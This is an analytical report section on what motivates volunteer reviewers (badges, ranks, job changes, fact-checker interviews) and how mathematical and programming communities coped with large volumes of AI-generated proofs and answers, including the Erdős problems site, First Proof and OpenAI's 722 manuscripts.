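Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers between May and September 2025 for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. The interviews covered Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers add corrections and context to misleading posts. X displays a note only when contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. Since June 2025, AI models have also been able to write notes, so volunteers now rate AI-written text, although they rate it for helpfulness rather than correctness.

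The fact-checkers worked for organisations active in 41 countries. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and many of the others agreed. They complained that notes often appear too late, that their quality varies, and that readers can't see what the note writers know about the subject. They also believed that participation declines because volunteers receive no pay or other incentives. They welcomed the speed of AI-written notes but worried about invented sources and confident mistakes, and wanted a person to make the final decision.

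Many proposed that volunteers handle claims anyone can check, such as an old photograph presented as new, while professionals investigate claims that are contested, harmful or technical. Some already read Community Notes to find leads for their own investigations. A platform for AI answers could divide the work in a similar way by asking non-specialists to look up the references first, so that experts read only answers whose sources exist. This would have saved an expert's time on the UQ answer with the invented journal reference.

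The interviews are weaker evidence on motives. Fact-checkers who explain why volunteers leave are guessing about other people, although Bozkurt and colleagues cite studies of Community Notes that also found many contributors drop out. The interviewees also have an interest in the outcome, since Meta has moved from professional fact-checkers towards its own version of Community Notes in the United States. Their support for a mixed system doesn't show that they would work in it for free, and Bozkurt and colleagues recommend that platforms give fact-checkers financial support.

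### Voting for a badge on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, gives users a Civic Duty badge for 300 votes on questions or answers and an Electorate badge for voting on 600 questions, provided they cast at least one question vote for every four answer votes. Users can see how many votes they still need. Voting is more like reviewing than writing answers is, because voters also judge other people's work, though a vote can take seconds.

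In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) tracked how much everyone who earned one of these badges voted before and after the day they received it. Voting rose substantially in the weeks before that day, then almost immediately fell back to near its earlier level. The researchers call this rise "steering".

Anderson and colleagues compared activities that count towards the badge with activities that don't, to separate the badge's effect from users' own plans. Voting rose while asking and answering stayed about the same, although someone with more free time should do more of all three. Before earning the Electorate badge, users voted more on questions and less on answers, which is hard to explain without the badge.

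But everyone in the sample earned the badge, and there was no comparison group that couldn't earn one. A user who votes a lot for a while for some other reason is likely to cross the 600 mark during that time, and the chart would look much the same. A better test is possible when a site introduces a badge after people have joined, because their earlier behaviour is on record. *Determining Impact of Social Media Badges* (2017) describes a Stack Overflow user who began to edit topic descriptions more often when the site introduced a badge for it, and returned to the old rate after receiving the badge. This still doesn't show what the user would have done without the badge.

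Anderson and colleagues also included only people who were active for at least 60 days before and after earning the badge. This keeps the groups comparable over time, but it excludes anyone who earned the badge and then left, the people a platform worried about retention most needs to know about.

Votes on questions were also significantly more positive before users earned the Electorate badge than after. Perhaps users in a hurry to earn it upvoted whatever they saw. If the same happened on a verification platform, a badge for the number of reviews would affect reviewers' verdicts as well as how many they gave.

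### How many people respond to a badge

An average can rise because everyone does a little more or because a few people do much more. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites*, examined 5,701 users who earned the Electorate badge in records from 2017 to 2019. Their statistical model estimates each user's normal rate of voting and then decides whether that person departed from it around day 0. It sorted the users into four groups:

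| Behaviour around the Electorate badge | Users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,602 | 63.2% |
| More votes on active days before the badge, then a lower but steady rate | 1,130 | 19.8% |
| Far more voting before the badge, then close to none | 772 | 13.5% |
| Steady, low voting before the badge, then close to none | 197 | 3.5% |

Only about a third of the users sped up for the badge. Most of the others seem to have earned it by doing what they would have done anyway. The last two groups, 17 percent of the total, almost stopped voting afterwards. They may have stayed active in other ways, since the analysis counts only votes on questions. The model also assumes that a badge can't raise activity after day 0, so it could not have detected users who did more in the long run because of the badge. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) also finds that the response to a badge depends on the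 type of user.

Hoernle and colleagues also discovered that part of the rise on day 0 is an illusion. Suppose a user's daily votes vary randomly around an average that never changes. For a badge with a high threshold, the expected number of votes on the day the user earns it is

votes on badge day = average + variance / average

A user who casts no votes on half of all days and 20 on the other half averages 10 votes a day, with a variance of 100. The formula therefore gives 10 + 100/10 = 20 votes on the badge day, twice the average, even though the user made no special effort. This happens because a running total can cross a threshold only on a day when it grows, and is more likely to cross it on a day when it grows a lot. The proof covers only the badge day, so it can't explain a rise that lasts for weeks. But a platform that charts its reviewers' activity around a badge should expect a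 peak even if the badge doesn't change their behavior.

The team applied the same model to reputation points, which users earn mainly when others approve of their posts. At 1,000 points, a user becomes an "established user" and gains some minor privileges. Of 71,795 people who reached that level, 96 percent showed no change in activity around the time they did.

By contrast, editing fell to almost nothing after users reached 2,000 points. From that point, their edits to other people's posts take effect immediately, without review, which should have made editing easier. But the edits also stop earning points, which Hoernle and colleagues think is a plausible reason for the drop. If so, some people had been editing for the points, and a platform that stops rewarding reviewers once it trusts them could lose their help when it is most valuable.

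### Reaching a rank

*Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* (Goes, Guo and Lin, 2016) studied a large question-and-answer site where users rise through ranks by collecting points. Users worked harder as they approached a rank, and their contributions dropped significantly after they reached it. Both effects were smaller at higher ranks.

The study compares each user's effort at different distances from a rank with the same user's effort at other times, so permanent differences between keen and reluctant users can't produce the result. *Online Companion for Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* reports that the analysis of the first rank covers 994 users and also adjusts for calendar month and length of membership. Effort drops whether it is measured by questions attempted, questions solved or points at stake.

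The comparison can't rule out short bursts of enthusiasm as an explanation. People are more likely to reach a rank during an unusually active period, and such periods tend to end on their own. As with the badges, everyone in the sample could see the ranks, so there is no record of how the same users would have behaved without them.

The companion paper also reports that, oddly, users appeared to slow down before they reached the rank if the researchers counted only points already received. Users receive points only when an asker accepts their solution, which can take a while, so they probably knew more points were on the way and considered the goal as good as reached. A reviewer who has submitted enough reviews for a badge may likewise relax while the platform is still deciding whether to accept them.

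It's less clear whether effort recovers later. In the simplest models, effort rises slowly as users collect points beyond the first rank. But in a smaller sample of 129 users, where the researchers measured distance from the rank in time instead of points, effort kept falling.

### Getting a new job

*Models of motive* left open whether contributors slow down once they have a job offer, which, unlike a badge or a rank, is a reward from outside the site. Xu, Nian and Cabral (2020), in *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, compared Stack Overflow users' activity before and after they started a new job. Activity that can raise a user's reputation fell by 23.7 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for activity that can't.

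The second figure matters because new employees are busy and would probably spend less time on the site whatever their motives. If being busy reduces both kinds of activity equally, it explains 7.4 percentage points of the decline, and the remaining 16.3 points reflect a weaker need to impress employers. In an early draft, Xu and colleagues call this method difference-in-differences, because it compares two changes instead of two levels.

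A busy person may not cut back equally on answering questions and minor site upkeep. Writing a good answer probably takes more concentration, so it could suffer more from a full day at work. A new job may also involve different technology from the one a user knows how to answer questions about. Xu and colleagues report direct evidence against several such explanations, including a mismatch of skills. But they couldn't randomly assign jobs, and users who expected to move may have contributed more beforehand to attract employers. In that case, part of the fall is due to the end of a job search, which is still a career motive but a more temporary one.

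In the same data, users still did 76 percent of their earlier reputation-building work after getting a new job. Some may already have been thinking about their next career move, but most of the work evidently didn't depend on getting the new job.

### A few people do most of the work

In MathOverflow's first year, 5,268 people contributed at least one question or answer, and the site collected about 27,300 answers. According to Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2.4 percent of users wrote half of the answers. On average, these users wrote about 41 times as many answers as everyone else. Asking was less concentrated, with 6.3 percent of users posting half of the questions. The median time between a contributor's first and last login was only 42 days, though many had joined too recently to show a longer record. The studies of Community Notes that Bozkurt and colleagues cite also found that a small minority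 writes most of the notes.

If the hypothetical platform in *Models of capacity* had the same distribution, one of its 50 reviewers would do about 40 percent of the work. With four-hour reviews, this would take 40 hours a month, which few volunteers could manage, so the verification of hard answers is probably less concentrated than answering on MathOverflow. If five of the 50 instead did half of the work, each would give ten hours a month, and the other 45 would give just over one hour each. If one of the five left, the platform would lose 2 percent of its reviewers but settle 10 percent fewer answers, 11.25 a month instead of 12.5. Replacing that person would take nine typical recruits, almost as many as the platform attracts in a month, and more if few of them worked in the right subfield.

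When a few people write most of the verdicts, their personal standards also shape the published record. UQ's reviewers disagreed on whether "nobody knows" can count as a correct answer. If the busiest reviewer on a platform thinks it can, most such answers will be marked correct.

A platform should therefore track the share of reviews that its busiest reviewers write in each subfield, as well as its average dropout rate. If one person writes nearly all the reviews in a subfield, the most useful recruit is a second reviewer there, even if other subfields have longer queues.

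### Where stated motives and behaviour disagree

Hoernle and colleagues also surveyed Stack Overflow users, whom they recruited through an advertisement on the site and paid with a $10 voucher. They had 70 valid responses. When asked why they took part, 87 percent chose increasing their own knowledge, 69 percent contributing to the community, 50 percent raising their reputation score and 24 percent earning badges. Among those who voted on posts, only 13 percent named a badge as a reason for voting. With so few volunteers for the survey, these figures are rough, but they allow a second comparison between words and records:

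| Reward or motive | What people said | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping others on MathOverflow | Senior mathematicians rated it higher than students did | They also posted more answers |
| Reputation on MathOverflow | Lowest of seven motives | The score of an answer best predicts further answers |
| Badges on Stack Overflow | 24% named them as a reason to take part | About a third of Electorate earners sped up before the badge |
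| Privileges on Stack Overflow | Most said these motivated them to earn reputation | 4% changed their activity around the 1,000-point mark |

People don't always understate selfish motives. Mathematicians played down reputation, but programmers said that privileges mattered to them. Yet the records show hardly any response to privileges. Hoernle and colleagues suggest that privileges may help keep people engaged without causing a spurt of activity just before each threshold. Their method would miss this effect because it looks only for changes near the threshold.

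The groups in the third row also differ. Anyone who has cast 600 votes is unusually committed, while the survey included people who rarely vote. So the gap between 24 percent and a third doesn't show that anyone misreported their motives.

Asking people directly seems least reliable for career motives. The MathOverflow questionnaire combined career advantage with other kinds of reputation, and mathematicians may not want to admit, or may not notice, that their answers also advertise them. The job-change study avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on self-reports. But it covers programmers, whose employers can look at Stack Overflow. A new job should make less difference to reviewers on a site that employers don't read.

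### Keeping reviewers after the first badge or a new job

*Field experiments on invitations, thanks and awards* suggested thanking people for their first review. The badge records also show a risk that people will contribute much less in the days after a reward. If expert reviewers behaved like the Electorate earners, about one in six would nearly stop once they had the badge. The platform could send each new badge holder a specific answer to check in their own subfield, instead of leaving them to return to the queue, though nobody has tested this on expert reviewers.

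Another option is to offer more badges. In Anderson and colleagues' model, several badges of similar value, spaced roughly evenly, work best. Goes and colleagues found that higher ranks had smaller effects, which suggests that each additional badge will achieve less, so a platform would probably gain more from a second and third badge than from a tenth. The same finding suggests that experienced contributors slow down less after each badge.

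Reviewers who change jobs may still contribute. If a third of the hypothetical platform's reviewers changed jobs in a year and each then gave 24 percent less time, the platform would lose about 8 percent of its capacity. With a monthly dropout rate of 20 percent, it loses more than twice that every month to people who leave the platform. Asking a reviewer who has just changed jobs for one answer every three months is therefore better than removing them from the list for being slow.

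The appeal to volunteers might also change as their careers progress. *Models of motive* suggests signed reports, which suit students and postdocs, but a professor may respond better to hearing who needed the answer and how they used it. The MathOverflow records don't support dropping recognition for senior people, though, since high scores preceded further answers at every career stage.

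## Case reports: volunteer communities that received AI answers in bulk

The mathematicians and programmers in the previous section mostly dealt with answers that other people had written. Since late 2022, several volunteer communities have had to handle large numbers of AI answers, whether or not they had a plan for checking them.

### The Erdős problems site

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions across more than 1,000 papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician behind the *FrontierMath Erdős* test, began collecting them in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put the list online for his own convenience and thought perhaps nobody else would use it. He still curates the site, which includes working out what Erdős meant when a question is ambiguous and tracking which questions people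 have solved.

Most of the public checking happens in a comment section that Bloom added in August 2025. That November, Wouter van Doorn, a customer-service company employee who had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress he had made on a problem without using AI. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, replied the same day that he had found a flaw. After a quick exchange, Tao agreed that the argument worked. Journal referees rarely respond that quickly, and van Doorn says the site changed his life.

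People post AI proofs in the same comments. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted one that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained for problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Ten days later, the pair had a solution to problem 728. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify the logic, and nobody found an earlier proof.

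Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the chatbots' answers, but with Barreto's help he has found mathematicians willing to do it. In May 2026 he and Barreto published a paper on problem 1196 with Tao, Jared Lichtman of Stanford and other established researchers. Co-authoring such a paper gives an expert a career benefit that UQ doesn't offer. But 1196 was one of the pair's more significant results, and most AI solutions to Erdős problems are too minor to earn anyone co-authorship.

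### How the load grew in 2026

From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, between five and six a month. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, an independent tracker of the site's database, counts 177 such changes between September 2025 and 17 October 2026, or about 13 a month. The changes came in bursts, with 28 in January 2026, 22 in April, 19 in May and only 3 in June. Some of these solutions were found without AI, and others are old proofs that somebody rediscovered, so the increase doesn't measure what AI contributed.

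The tracker also leaves out claims that nobody has assessed yet. Tao started a public wiki of AI contributions that has a category for claims "pending assessment". That category used to hold one or two claims at a time. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Tao wrote on Mastodon that nearly twenty full or partial solutions were waiting. If claims were settled as fast as statuses changed on the site in April and May, this backlog would take about a month to clear, but at June's rate it would take more than six months.

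By August the problem had grown. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, wrote that sites such as Bloom's contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. He thought many were probably correct, but no expert had volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of the proofs, and several submitters had said they were unqualified to judge. These proofs still needed expert verification, like the 87 candidate answers that UQ's reviewers never reached.

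Lean now does part of the verification. When the tracker began in September 2025, about three of the site's 352 solved problems had a solution in Lean. By 17 October 2026, 313 of 576 did. At least 79 of the Lean solutions are for problems already counted as solved at the start, so people have been formalising old results as well as new claims. The queue of solutions awaiting review may still be long. Between 9 September and 17 October the tracker recorded only one change to "resolved", while Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* as solved between August and 29 October. Some of the 17 may have been solved in the last days of that period, or the site may have fallen behind.

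### What the work costs the volunteers

Bloom told Quanta that many people who post AI proofs can't check them. They ask the AI to write the proof, check it and turn it into a paper, which may run to 100 or 200 pages. He said no human has read the paper or is going to read it.

The length of AI proofs is only part of what makes them hard to review. Tao argues that in a proof by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, so the reader knows where to slow down. Polishing by AI removes these signs. A reviewer then has to treat every step as a possible weak point, which should increase the hours per review even when the proof is correct.

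Some of the best-qualified people now do less on these problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, has stopped trying because he sees no point once AI can do it. Tao has stepped away from the site's community to get other work done. Neither is reported to have left because of the checking, but their attention made the site attractive to people like van Doorn. Van Doorn still enjoys it, and says he simplifies and generalises what the AI systems produce until he understands it. This gives him a reason to read AI proofs closely that has little to do with judging whether they are correct.

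Tao's proposals would move work back to the people who submit proofs. He endorses the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 set of recommendations on AI and mathematics, under which authors should disclose the tools they used, give precise references and supply formal proofs where feasible. His own, stricter rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also wants mathematicians to give less prestige to proving things first and more to refereeing and explaining, because referees now work "voluntarily and largely without credit". On Bloom's site, the talk rule would exclude most of the long papers Bloom complains about, along with any correct proofs among them.

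### The Gemini study: 700 problems, 13 useful answers

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia, built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, explain that they could not have evaluated answers to every problem, because few people can judge such answers and each judgment takes them a long time. They therefore narrowed the field in stages:

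| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers left after a first check by mathematicians, most of them from other fields | 27 |
| Answers that resolved what Erdős meant to ask | 13 |

Five of the 13 appear to be new, three of them only for one part of a multi-part problem. The other eight were already in the literature. Aletheia found the published solution in five of those cases, and in the other three it worked out an answer that people later found in print.

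After the first human check, the specialists had to study 27 answers instead of 212 to find 13 useful ones, or about two for each useful answer instead of about 16. This supports having non-specialists check first, as the fact-checkers in the previous section recommended. Feng and colleagues wanted a fast check and accepted that it might be noisier, but they don't report how many good answers it discarded.

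Graders could classify 200 of the 212 answers, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Sometimes the site or Erdős had left out a condition, but more often Aletheia had misread a technical term. These 50 answers probably explain why only 27 answers reached the specialists when 63 were technically correct.

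The team spent the most effort on finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the right question, more than on checking the proofs. Lean can't help determine either. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature and asked outside experts. An estimate of four hours per review, like the one in *Models of capacity*, may therefore be too low for a platform that also wants to say whether an answer is new.

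Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five new solutions was worth a research paper on its own, and that the right expert could easily have found any of them. That is discouraging for a volunteer, who might spend days confirming a result that mathematicians hardly care about. The DeepMind project addressed this by putting all 13 results into one paper. Of its 24 authors, 18 are credited with a mathematical contribution, including Barreto.

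### First Proof: an open call, then appointed referees

First Proof, the research-level test whose grading figures appear in earlier sections, began without formal grading. In February 2026 its organisers published ten questions from their own research, keeping their proofs private. For a week, anyone could try the questions with any AI system. *First Proof* (2026) acknowledged that a human expert would have to assess the answers, but the organisers left this to an informal online discussion. OpenAI attempted all ten questions, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) likewise says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Tao called the overall response chaotic, with many more plausible solutions than experts or software could readily verify.

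For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and their fellow organisers accepted only four AI systems and ran each once on ten new problems. They limited each answer to 12 pages, so the 39 solutions came to at most 468 pages, about as much as three or four of the papers Bloom describes. After months of preparation, the systems ran from 28 May to 1 June, the referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June, and the organisers published every report on 10 June.

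The funding resembles the common fund suggested in *Trials of payment, deadlines and obligation for reviewers*. Abouzaid and Srivastava report unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, part of which gave each referee "modest research funding". The referees knew the solutions only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. OpenAI thus helped pay for the grading of its own model, but it did not choose the referees, and they were not told which solutions were its own. The organisers also asked the people who wrote the problems not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026.

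The referees graded everything after accepting an invitation, travelling to a meeting and receiving some money. This is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that any one of these arrangements was necessary.

A third batch followed on 14 October 2026, with five systems and ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* reports that ProofCouncil passed on nine problems, GPT-6 Astra on seven, MerLean on four, Siege on three and Humanize on none. That makes 23 passes out of a possible 50. An answer could pass with minor errors, and the scoring differed from the second batch, so the two results don't show a trend. But with close to half of the answers passing, the shift from refuting answers to confirming them that *Models of capacity* described may already have begun.

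### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In May 2026, OpenAI announced its first big mathematical result of the year: a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on distances between points. The company also published a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed whether the proof was correct and why it mattered. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results. On 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts at once.

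The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, statements and citations.

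Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results from the remaining 719 manuscripts in Lean. No appointed group of referees has reviewed the rest. OpenAI acknowledged that the level of verification varied and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. It had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study, about how to release the results, but the panel hasn't endorsed them.

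Giving each of the other 419 manuscripts two four-hour reviews would take 3,352 hours. The hypothetical platform in *Models of capacity*, with its 100 hours a month, would need almost three years, and paying reviewers $85 an hour would cost about $285,000. Each review would probably take longer than four hours. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

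Mathematicians objected to the workload and to having had no say in it. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* describes the complaint that OpenAI made the claims and the mathematical community has to find out whether they are true. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI altogether. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The association reportedly has 752 members, so it doesn't speak for the profession. But its call could make reviewing for a company look disloyal, and narrow subfields have so few qualified reviewers that a few refusals would matter.

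The release may also have hurt the people best able to check it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told Business Insider that it had wiped out the research programmes of some early-career mathematicians, and that they might now talk less openly about their work. A researcher who has spent two years on a problem can judge a solution faster than almost anyone, but may not much want to check the proof that ended the project. Tao had raised a related worry in September (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, so people have a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. Platforms that rely on askers to publish their questions would be affected first.

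The closest OpenAI has come to addressing this is an offer of help. It published rules for revising and citing the papers, keeps a public record of changes, and announced support for workshops, conferences and other programmes where researchers can examine the results. Workshops could work well if they resemble First Proof's meeting at Harvard, but OpenAI would still choose which results to show the experts unless it lets someone else choose.

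### Stack Exchange: a ban, a strike and an experiment

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a week moderators at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers written with it. They explained that people were posting thousands of these answers, which looked good but were often wrong, and that spotting the errors usually required a close reading by someone who knew the subject. The volunteers who maintain the site's quality couldn't keep up.

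The ban made the volunteer moderators' job easier and quicker because they only had to decide whether a chatbot had written an answer, not whether it was correct. But it removed correct AI answers along with wrong ones, and moderators could mistake a human's answer for a chatbot's. In late May 2023, the company that runs the network told moderators that in nearly all cases they should stop removing posts and suspending users on suspicion of AI use. It argued that the detection methods were unreliable and drove away genuine contributors.

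Many moderators went on strike on 5 June. They objected that the company had imposed the policy without consulting them, and that its private instructions to them differed from the published version. The strike ended in early August, after negotiations in which the company agreed on indicators that moderators could use to identify and remove AI posts. It also made commitments about consulting them on future policies and about public access to the site's data. The strikers wanted control over the posts they had to handle and a say in the rules, and none of the terms involved payment.

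In 2025 Stack Overflow tried generating AI answers itself. Its *Answer Assistant* describes the experiment, which ran only on Stack Exchange sites whose moderators had agreed to take part. A language model drafted an answer to any question that met the site's criteria. Moderators and users with enough reputation could see, edit and vote on the draft, which carried a warning that it might be wrong. The answer became public if enough of them verified it and its score was positive.

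This is almost the form of community verification that UQ proposed, on sites that already had the reviewers. Two features of the design look weak. Reputation points measure how much someone has contributed to a site, not how well they know the subject of a particular question. The finished answer also appeared under the name "Answer Bot", so the company's announcement promised no visible credit to the people who checked and corrected it. The company planned to monitor participation and answer quality but doesn't seem to have published any results, so other platforms can't learn whether people took part in the most direct test of unpaid verification on an established platform.

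### iNaturalist and Community Notes

On iNaturalist, people upload photographs of plants and animals, and volunteers, some of them leading specialists, identify the species. In June 2025 the organisation announced a grant from Google's charitable arm to develop generative AI that would explain how to tell species apart, partly by drawing on comments the identifiers had written. Many identifiers protested, and some said they would leave or delete their accounts. They feared that fluent text with small mistakes would spread through a site they had spent years correcting. They also disliked that an AI company might benefit from explanations they had given other naturalists for free.

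The site had not yet received AI text in bulk when the identifiers protested. They were reacting to an announcement, which suggests that a platform can lose volunteers' goodwill before it asks them to check any AI answers. The protest alone doesn't show how many identifications the site lost, since some of those who threatened to leave may have stayed.

Community Notes, whose volunteers now also rate AI-written notes, has drawn many more people to judge AI text than any mathematical site could. Raters need no training in the subject because they can often judge a short note by reading it and opening a link, so almost any user can replace one who drops out. Notes need approval from people who usually disagree, which is a reasonable safeguard against political bias. This rule offers less protection against technical errors that readers on both sides would miss, which are the kind UQ needs its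 reviewers to find.

### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in who wanted the answers, who controlled what came in, what the reviewers received and who else stood to gain:

| Case | Who wanted the answers | Who limited what came in | What reviewers got | Who else gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős site | Enthusiasts and some specialists | Hardly anyone | Discussion, occasionally a joint paper | AI companies, as publicity |
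| Gemini study | The research team | The research team | Authorship | Google |
| First Proof, second batch | The organisers | The organisers | Research funding, a meeting | Developers whose systems did well |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | OpenAI, some specialists | OpenAI | Nothing fixed in advance | OpenAI |
| Stack Overflow, 2022 | Individual askers | Nobody, then moderators | Nothing extra | People collecting reputation points |
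| Answer Assistant | Individual askers | The company and each site's moderators | No named credit | The company |
| Community Notes | Readers of disputed posts | X | Nothing extra | X |

Reviewers checked every answer in the Gemini study and in First Proof's second batch, where the organisers first counted the available experts and then decided how many answers to admit. On Bloom's site, on Stack Overflow in 2022 and after OpenAI's release, the people who posted answers determined how many there were to check, and they did almost none of the checking themselves.

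People seem more willing to check answers to questions that interest them, but some questions interest few people. Many of UQ's verdicts came from the people who had asked the questions. Erdős is no longer alive to check answers to his, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems AI solved until the Erdős problems site revived them. Famous problems attract readers without any reward, but correct proofs probably go unchecked longest when nobody was curious about the problem.

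Credit worked best as a name on a paper, which academics already value. Commercial profit alone doesn't seem to have deterred experts. Mathematicians refereed for First Proof although AI companies had donated money, and nine of them wrote about OpenAI's result in May. The October release also benefited OpenAI, and it drew calls for a boycott. The size of that release may not be what people resented most, because by then OpenAI had also faced a dispute over credit for an earlier result, and it was asking for far more work without having arranged for anyone to do it.

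None of these comparisons isolates a cause. First Proof's first two batches come closest, since the same project set ten problems each time, four months apart. But between batches the organisers limited the number of systems, ran the tests themselves, capped the length of answers, recruited referees, gave them money and brought them together in one building. Any of these changes could explain why the second batch was graded, as could the fact that the first was never meant to be graded. The cases also became public mostly because something went wrong or a large company was involved. A small community whose experts checked AI answers without incident, or quietly stopped checking them, would probably have left no report.
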